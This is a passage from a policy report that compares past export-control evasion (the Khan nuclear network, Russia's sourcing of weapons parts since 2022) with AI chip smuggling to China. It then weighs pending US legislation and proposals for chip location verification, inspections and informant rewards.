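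The workshop bought 300 tonnes of aluminium in Singapore, in a grade that no export rule covered, and shipped 14 kinds of component to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. Its delivery papers listed no destination beyond Dubai. There the network changed the cargo's description to "used machinery" and loaded it for Libya, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, a digest of a press report. Dubai was a transshipment point for centrifuge parts, as Singapore and Malaysia have been for AI servers.

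The network fell because intelligence agencies had recruited people inside it. On 4 October 2003 American and Italian officials diverted the ship, the *BBC China*, to the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers. The police list of the main items adds up to about 25,000 parts, or roughly 2.5% of what Libya needed. Malaysian nuclear experts who saw photographs could not say for certain that the parts were for centrifuges, so an ordinary customs officer could not have identified them. Tahir told the police that nobody intercepted other equipment for Libya on the same ship or another consignment that arrived two weeks later. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December.

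Khan had been buying for almost 30 years by then. Albright and Hinderstein attribute the network's survival to weak export controls and willing suppliers, including some in countries that had promised to restrict nuclear exports. Many manufacturers reasoned that a competitor would make the sale if they did not, according to a report reviewed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Aluminium tube and valves also have many legitimate uses.

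Governments sometimes chose not to act on what they knew. *Why the U.S. let Pakistan nuclear scientist AQ Khan off the hook* (Chellaney, 2021) repeats a claim by Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, that the CIA advised the Netherlands against arresting Khan in 1975 and again in 1986. This is one politician's recollection, made public in 2005, but it fits the Arms Control Association's account of US policy in the 1980s, when Washington needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan and turned a "blind eye" to Pakistan's nuclear work.

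Libya left much of the equipment it bought from Khan in its crates because it lacked the skills to use it. The CIA believed Khan had charged $100 million, while the Libyans thought the price was $200 million. The designs have outlasted the network. Investigators found digital copies in Thailand, Malaysia and South Africa, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011).

### Russia since 2022

In February 2022 the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and others cut off exports of chips, electronics and much industrial equipment to Russia. The AI chip rules cover only powerful processors, but the Russian controls extend to ordinary parts because Russian missiles use them for guidance. Euromaidan Press' *Russia imports more food, fewer machines as sanctions tighten* reports that the group OSINT for Ukraine catalogued over 5,000 foreign components in nearly 200 Russian weapon systems,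 including chips from the American makers Texas Instruments and Analog Devices in Iskander ballistic missiles.

The American, European, Japanese and British governments used such finds to draw up a common high-priority list. Since 2024 it has contained 50 customs codes in four tiers. The top tier consists of the four codes for integrated circuits, and lower tiers cover radio equipment, capacitors, bearings and machine tools. Banks and freight companies can screen shipments by customs code without knowing what the parts do. But the codes are broad, and the one for processors covers chips used in washing machines as well as those used in cruise missiles.

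#### Fall and recovery

The controls had a large effect for a few months. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said in June 2022 that worldwide chip exports to Russia had fallen by about 90%. Russian companies then found new suppliers. A January 2024 study co-written by researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics put Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", essentially those on the high-priority list, at about $8.8 billion for the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the invasion.

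These figures do not give the exact size of the rebound, because they cover different goods and are in dollars, and Russia was paying more for each part. Still, most of the trade had clearly returned within two years.

Sellers in several other places replaced the Western ones. Chinese exports of high-priority goods to Russia rose to more than $600 million in December 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment's count from Chinese customs data. Hong Kong firms sent Russia about $750 million of these goods in the last five months of that year, according to the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong, a campaign group. Many of these firms were recently founded trading companies that bought from ordinary distributors.

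Turkey reported $158 million of such exports to Russia and five neighbouring countries in the first nine months of 2023, three times as much as a year earlier, the *Financial Times* found. The Emirates' sales of electronic parts to Russia grew about sevenfold in 2022, to some $280 million, according to Russian customs data in Novaya Gazeta Europe. *A game of cat and mouse* (2025), from the Polish state research centre OSW, distinguishes countries such as Iran and North Korea, which may help Russia for political reasons, from Turkey and others that do it for profit. Governments that help for profit should be easier to dissuade.

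Goods also reach Russia through its customs union with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, whose lorries can cross into Russia without a customs inspection at the border. In the first seven months of 2025, EU deliveries to Russia were about 30% of their pre-sanctions level, while EU sales to the union's non-sanctioned members had grown significantly, according to the Gaidar Institute's *Russian and EAEU member states' foreign trade in H1 2025* (2025). Some of that growth is ordinary trade, since these countries also lost Russian suppliers.

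#### What Russia pays

Economists at BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, compared the prices China charged for export-controlled goods in 2021 and 2024. Prices rose by an average of 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for other customers. The value of China's ball bearing sales to Russia rose 76% while the quantity fell 13%, so each bearing cost about twice as much.

If Russia and other buyers paid the same prices in 2021, Russia was paying a premium of about 70% by 2024, near the middle of Epoch AI's range for the markup on smuggled AI chips in China. Trade totals in dollars therefore overstate how much Russia receives. At that premium, $1.9 billion of Chinese parts would have cost other customers about $1.1 billion.

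Russia can afford this because the controlled parts are a small share of what a missile costs. Machine tools are harder to replace. Euromaidan Press reports that China now supplies 71% of Russia's machine tools, up from 20% before the invasion, but that they are less precise than German or Japanese ones. Ukraine's Economic Security Council estimates that Russia had spent $18.2 billion on machine tools and components through evasion networks by mid-2024. The council campaigns for tougher sanctions, and its figure is hard to check independently.

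#### Pressure on banks and resellers

The US government had blacklisted individual resellers from the start, but their owners could register new companies faster than officials could list them. In June 2024 BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List, so that exporters would need a licence to supply any company using one of them. A reseller can also change its address, though that costs more than changing its name.

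Banks are fewer and have more to lose. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order under which foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry could lose access to the American financial system. Chinese and Turkish banks began to delay or refuse payments from Russia, including those for lawful goods. Turkey's total exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024, and China's fell by about 15% in March compared with a year earlier.

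China's recorded exports of high-priority goods to Russia fell by about half from their December 2023 peak, to roughly $300 million a month in early 2024. Part of the drop may be seasonal, or may reflect orders that buyers had brought forward, but its size and timing suggest that the order's threat to banks mattered. Exports then levelled off. Traders moved their payments to smaller regional banks and to agents who charged a commission. In the first half of 2025 China sold Russia $1.9 billion of high-priority goods, or about $317 million a month, according to OSW.

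#### The figures to 2026

China's sales of high-priority goods to Russia held steady in 2025 while its other trade with the country weakened. *China-Russia trade in early 2025* (Kalwasiński, 2025) reports that China's total exports to Russia fell 8.4% in the first half of the year, largely because it sold fewer cars. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 32/2025* (2025) reports that China's exports of industrial robots, ovens and metal-rolling machines to Russia doubled.

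Russia imported $279 billion of goods in 2025, 1.4% less than in 2024, and its imports of investment goods such as machinery fell, according to the Gaidar Institute's *Monitoring of Russia's Economic Outlook* (2026). High interest rates also discouraged Russian companies from buying machines, so sanctions explain only part of the fall in investment goods.

The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) reports a steeper drop in parallel imports, which are branded goods that traders bring in without the trademark owner's consent. They fell from $37.9 billion in January to November 2024 to $20.9 billion in the same months of 2025. The drop is poor evidence about weapons parts, because parallel imports are mostly consumer and industrial products and Russia had taken cosmetics and perfume off the permitted list.

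Measuring the trade has become harder. Russia no longer publishes its customs totals, as KSE Institute's *CHP tracker Q1 2026* (2026) explains, and researchers have relied on leaked or resold records of single shipments. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that the records for 2025 omit 180 categories of high-tech goods that earlier ones included. Analysts can still add up what other countries report selling to Russia. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* does this for 38 countries that accounted for 80% of Russia's trade in 2019, but they do not include Hong Kong or the Emirates. A fall in recorded trade since 2025 could therefore mean that Russia is buying less or hiding more.

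### How AI chips compare

| | Soviet machine tools | Khan's centrifuge parts | Russian weapons parts | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and number | Eight machines, four of them about 220 tonnes each | About a million small parts for one plant | Vast numbers of small, cheap parts | About 58,000 servers by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate |
| Support after sale | Installation, software, spare parts and a five-year service contract | Skills that Libya mostly lacked | Almost none | Helpful to small buyers, important for large clusters |
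| Sellers | A few toolmakers | Middlemen and workshops in several countries | Thousands of distributors | One dominant designer, a few server makers, many resellers |

AI servers are easy to move. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so 58,000 of them would weigh about 7,500 tonnes, or some 75 loads for a large cargo aircraft over several years. But their value makes them more conspicuous than the parts Russia obtains. A distributor may ship a reel of cheap chips without examining the order closely, whereas an order for 2,000 AI servers costs half a billion dollars and the buyer needs a site with enough power to run them.

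Illegal exports are easier to investigate when the equipment needs support after delivery. Toshiba Machine had to supply Leningrad with parts and software later, and those deliveries led to the only convictions. Russia's suppliers of missile parts leave no such trail because the parts need no servicing. AI chips fall in between, since they may need repair but Chinese workshops can fix individual processors. The chipmaking machines that SMIC bought from Applied Materials are more like Toshiba's, because their owner needs spare parts for decades.

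Controls are also easier to enforce when there are few sellers, as long as those sellers want to comply. Washington can ask Nvidia where its chips went, but nobody could ask every distributor that sells capacitors. Toshiba Machine, however, was one of very few companies that could make its propeller machines, and it hid the sale from its own government. In the Supermicro and Keelung cases, prosecutors accuse sales staff of similarly deceiving their employers.

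#### Where the comparison fails

Smuggling may help China less than it has helped Russia. A 70% markup on the chips in a missile hardly changes the missile's price, so Russia keeps buying them. But chips are the largest single cost of an AI data center, and a Chinese developer who pays double for them gets about half the computing power for the same money. High prices should therefore reduce Chinese companies' purchases much more than Russia's.

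Russia also borders China, which makes many of the parts Russia needs and does not take part in the sanctions. China has no such supplier, because no other country beyond the reach of American rules makes comparable AI chips in large numbers. Chinese companies can instead buy from domestic chipmakers, and until November 2026 they could also rent Nvidia's chips abroad. The Soviet navy could not use foreign machine tools remotely in this way to cut its propellers.

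The AI chip rules have less support abroad than the controls on the Soviet bloc and Russia. Singapore does not enforce them, although it restricted its own electronics exports to Russia in 2022. Japan punished Toshiba Machine because its sale to the Soviet Union broke Japanese law and angered the United States, which Japan relied on for its defence. American officials seeking a similar response from Malaysia have to persuade a government that sells data-center space to both American and Chinese customers.

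Finally, AI chips become outdated much faster than these other goods. Toshiba's machines could cut propellers for decades, and a centrifuge design from the 1970s still works. A chip that arrives two years late has lost much of its commercial value, so enforcement that only delays a shipment hurts a Chinese AI developer more than it hurt the Soviet navy.

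## Proposals to strengthen enforcement

Because AI chips lose value quickly, most proposals for stronger enforcement aim to expose a diversion within weeks instead of years. Three bills are closest to becoming law, and congressional leaders have agreed to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American military policy. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December 2026, according to Eastland. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the details below come from earlier versions and from people who told Eastland that the changes were minimal.

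| Bill | Main effect | Evasion it targets | Who objects or would lose sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location or inventory checks on AI chips sent abroad | Diversion after delivery | The chip industry's association, some cybersecurity and free-market groups |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; limits on remote use | Renting chips abroad | Nvidia |
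| Match Act | Allied controls on chipmaking machines to match American ones | Buying from Japan and the Netherlands what American firms may not sell | ASML, Tokyo Electron |

Beijing has denounced all three. President Trump has not endorsed them, although the White House added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence act because he wants the military spending. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

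A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, failed at this stage in 2025. It would have given American buyers priority access to AI chips, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Attaching a bill to the defence act also makes it harder to amend, because lawmakers vote on the whole package. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that this has stifled debate on the Chip Security Act.

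### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsor the bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether a chip has been diverted.

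The Commerce Department would decide which verification methods count. An earlier draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, signal-based location checks, and certifications by American companies that keep continuous control of their chips. The last option suits a large American cloud provider. Hao Global, the Texas front company, would not have qualified for it, because its office was vacant and it never ran a server.

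Critics who favour tracking think the bill is too slow. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the March text with the version of May 2025. She says she has no legal training, but she quotes the clauses, and the dates are easy to follow:

- Commerce would have a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days. If the bill becomes law this month, that means December 2027.
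- It would have two years, up from one, to assess stronger mechanisms, and then up to two more to impose them. It "may" do so, where the earlier text obliged it to. The last date is therefore about December 2030.
- Companies would have to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be. Commerce would have a year to write that rule, also up from 180 days.

Commerce could move faster than these maximum periods require. If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, about 280,000 chips would reach China in the first year. A year's notice would also let front companies stock up on untracked servers, much as buyers rushed to order before the AI Diffusion Rule.

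The reporting rule may be more useful than the location reading. Smugglers will block location checks on a chip in Shenzhen, so the usual sign of diversion would be a chip that stops responding. The bill gives owners "reasonable time" to repair a faulty mechanism, which would give smugglers the same time to move the chips.

Rehman's main complaint is that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which could follow a known schedule. A company that knows the date can fill a warehouse with borrowed or fake machines, as Company-1 allegedly did with thousands of replica servers. She argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

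The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees to implement the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate does not mention inspectors. If Commerce chose audits as its mechanism, the seller or a hired auditor would probably do most of them, and Company-1 allegedly fooled or entertained people in those roles.

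The office expects private companies' costs to stay below $214 million a year, but the estimate covers only the requirement to answer Commerce's questions. It leaves out what chipmakers and data centers would pay for the mechanisms, because the budget rules do not count conditions attached to an export licence as a cost imposed on business.

### Location checks by ping

In a ping-based check, a trusted "landmark" server in a known data center sends a message to a chip and times the reply. The chip signs its answer with a cryptographic identity, so another device cannot reply in its place. As with Nvidia's timing method, the delay limits how far away the chip can be, to about 100 kilometres for each millisecond of the round trip. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area. A ping gives only a maximum distance, not a point on a map, although El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026)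 likens the idea to Apple's Find My service. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning is unsuitable because an owner can fake the signal, and the signal often does not reach inside a data center.

The method can easily tell a chip in Malaysia from one in China because the countries are far apart, but Taiwan is harder. Taipei is about 250 kilometres from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a chip has to answer a server in Taipei within 2.5 milliseconds to prove that it is not in Fuzhou. Ordinary network delays could push the response past that limit, so an honest owner might fail the check unless a landmark was close by.

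In September 2026 three researchers at CSET, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published a comparison of methods for detecting diverted chips. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Mailing in chips, inspecting by video and using inventory software all fell short on security. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and levels of smuggling. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

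The cost result is strong, since no plausible price for an inspector's visit reversed it. The effectiveness result is weaker, because the simulations had to assume how often smugglers could defeat a ping, and nobody has tested the system against real smugglers. Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations and recommends keeping inspections for follow-up. His findings also raise a problem for the bill. According to Eastland, the current version would accept inventory monitoring instead of location tracking, but inventory software is one of the methods CSET rejected.

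*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that building a software-only version of the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. That is about the cost of four BIS employees for one year, at the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 each.

### The objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's own staff told him otherwise in technical discussions, where their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising MIT Technology Review). The staff put nothing in writing, Nvidia has not confirmed his account, and Foster did not ask why the company was not already doing this.

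His account relies on one politician's memory, and he has an interest in passing his bill. But on 30 November Nvidia decided to require cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which makes it hard to argue that location verification is infeasible. Calling it untested is still fair. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, but that doesn't show the system would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may want it to fail.

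A more serious worry is that hackers could exploit a feature built for tracking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s scheme to build phones that gave the government access to encrypted calls. Only one commercial phone ever used it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that foreign customers could lose trust in American chips, and notes that the bill does not specify what happens if someone breaks the protected part of the chip that the check relies on.

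Supporters answer that the bill does not require any way to switch a chip off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause is clear, and a ping reveals much less than the Clipper chip would have. But Foster has weakened this reply by planning to propose a law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online, as Infobae reports. A foreign buyer could reasonably see that as a kill switch, and might wonder whether the tracking bill is a first step towards it.

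The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to spoof than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that a smuggler with a large data center would have to fake the location of thousands of chips, and could slip up on any of them. This argument seems right for buyers like Company-1 but is less persuasive for a dealer with 200 chips.

Location checks do not address chip rental. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a middleman with ties to China. The bill's supporters do not claim that it solves this problem, which is left to the AI Overwatch Act.

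### Chip sales, rented chips and machines

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren sponsor the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate. As introduced in the House, it would make Commerce notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences for China, and Congress could block a licence by joint resolution. A House committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The power to block licences is limited because the president could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

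The version Eastland describes would also block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. Current rules already keep Blackwells out of China, and Trump has repeatedly said he supports that, so the immediate effect would be small. The ban would stop him, or a successor, from allowing sales as part of a trade deal. It would do nothing to stop smuggling, and it would keep Blackwells scarce in China, which makes smuggling them profitable.

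The provisions on remote access matter more for evasion. Industry lawyers doubt that BIS had the authority to issue its November 2026 rule on rented computing power, and a statute would largely settle the question. The Korea Times, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia has lobbied hard against limits on what Chinese companies may use abroad.

The Match Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Pete Ricketts, targets the gap between American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies, and if that failed to close the gap, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, though only part of that would be at risk. An earlier version of the bill would have barred toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in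 China, but negotiators have agreed to let them do so with American permission. The effect of that concession would depend largely on how readily Commerce gave permission, since old machines need parts and repairs for decades. The negotiating period is also a weakness, because Chinese factories have used earlier delays to order years' worth of equipment.

### Informants, officers and surprise visits

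In June 2025, CNAS published the most complete list of other proposals, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who also produced the first widely used estimate of smuggled chips. One proposal is to pay informants, as America's financial markets regulator does. That regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that their tips bring in. It has paid out over $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties.

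Insiders have exposed several schemes without any reward. An anonymous tip started Singapore's fraud case, and a disgruntled manager wrote the letter that exposed Toshiba Machine. A reward could be large enough to tempt a warehouse manager or a broker's accountant to report a scheme. If someone reported a $10 million diversion and BIS collected the maximum fine of twice its value, a share of 10 to 30 percent would be $2 million to $6 million.

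The reward depends on collecting the fine, however, and front companies rarely have any money, so informants would have more reason to report a server maker or a distributor. BIS would also need staff to follow up the tips, and its auditors have found it slow to act on the warnings it already gets. Senators introduced a bill to create a reward programme, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in April 2025, but it is not one of the three bills in the defence package. CNAS also proposed letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as they already can in cases of fraud against the government.

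The simplest proposal is more funding. CNAS urged Congress to give BIS $313 million for 2026, $78 million more than Congress provided. It argued that fines would recoup the money, since several smuggling schemes from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. That estimate is based on the legal maximum and assumes the defendants can pay.

More officers would achieve little if they kept announcing their visits. Testing a random sample of servers makes an inspection much harder to fake, at almost no extra cost. If half the servers in a warehouse are replicas, an inspector who switches on seven at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one replica. If only a tenth are replicas, the inspector needs to test 44 for the same chance. The method works only if the owner cannot choose which servers are tested and has no time to borrow real ones.

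Surprise visits abroad would need the buyer's consent in advance. BIS could make that consent a condition of a licence, which buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries now usually need. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends saving visits for high-risk exports because they are labour-intensive. It describes video inspections as cheaper but easier to stage, including with AI-generated footage.

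### Resellers, a registry and transit governments

Servers often disappear at the second or third sale. CNAS wanted chip companies to impose their own customer checks on distributors, and BIS to require a notice whenever anyone exports, re-exports or sells a controlled chip. BIS could do this under its existing powers. Its November rule does part of this by requiring licences or monthly reports for chips going to five countries, but a server can still change hands in India or Taiwan without BIS hearing of it.

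The Chip Security Act would require companies that need no licence to give the Commerce Department information about their chip sales on request. The Congressional Budget Office expects companies to have this information readily available, which is probably true of server makers but doubtful for small resellers.

A registry would combine these records, listing each chip's serial number, location and user. IAPS recommends one to accompany location checks, since investigators can trace a missing chip more easily if they can see at once who last bought it. The March text of the Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to keep such a record but not require it. Rehman thinks it should be compulsory. Chipmakers and server makers already hold most of the data, so the main burden would fall on distributors, who would have to reveal their customers, and on BIS, whose specialists still track inspections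 in spreadsheets.

Transit countries could use the same records. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers in his country, and Singapore's police have been asking for help with Supermicro's correspondence for over a year. Washington could agree to share such records in exchange for inspections and prosecutions. Taiwan went further in a trade agreement with the United States, promising to add AI servers to its own control list, which would let local prosecutors charge the export itself. Such deals use up some of Washington's bargaining power in trade talks. The partner also loses business with China, and a government that sells data-center space to both sides will want something in return.

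### Whether tighter rules help Huawei

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told House members on 1 December that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. The Business Times considers this the strongest argument against the bills. Without competition from Nvidia, Huawei can sell everything it makes, use the income to improve its products and eventually compete abroad.

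Huang's argument applies mainly to limits on lawful sales, so it is more relevant to the AI Overwatch Act than to the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act would not close a market, but it would reduce lawful sales somewhat, because it would bar exports of advanced chips that lack a security mechanism, and the Congressional Budget Office expects it to lead BIS to deny more export licences. Even against the AI Overwatch Act, the argument has limited force for now, because Beijing has been holding back lawful H200s and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Huawei already has most of the protection that Huang warns about, and its output depends more on the supply of memory and machines than on demand.

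The Match Act would tighten that limit on Huawei's output, which is the best reason to pass the two bills together. It would also give Chinese toolmakers a protected market of their own. They are further behind than Huawei is, so the benefit to China would take longer to appear, but a working machine would be useful for decades.
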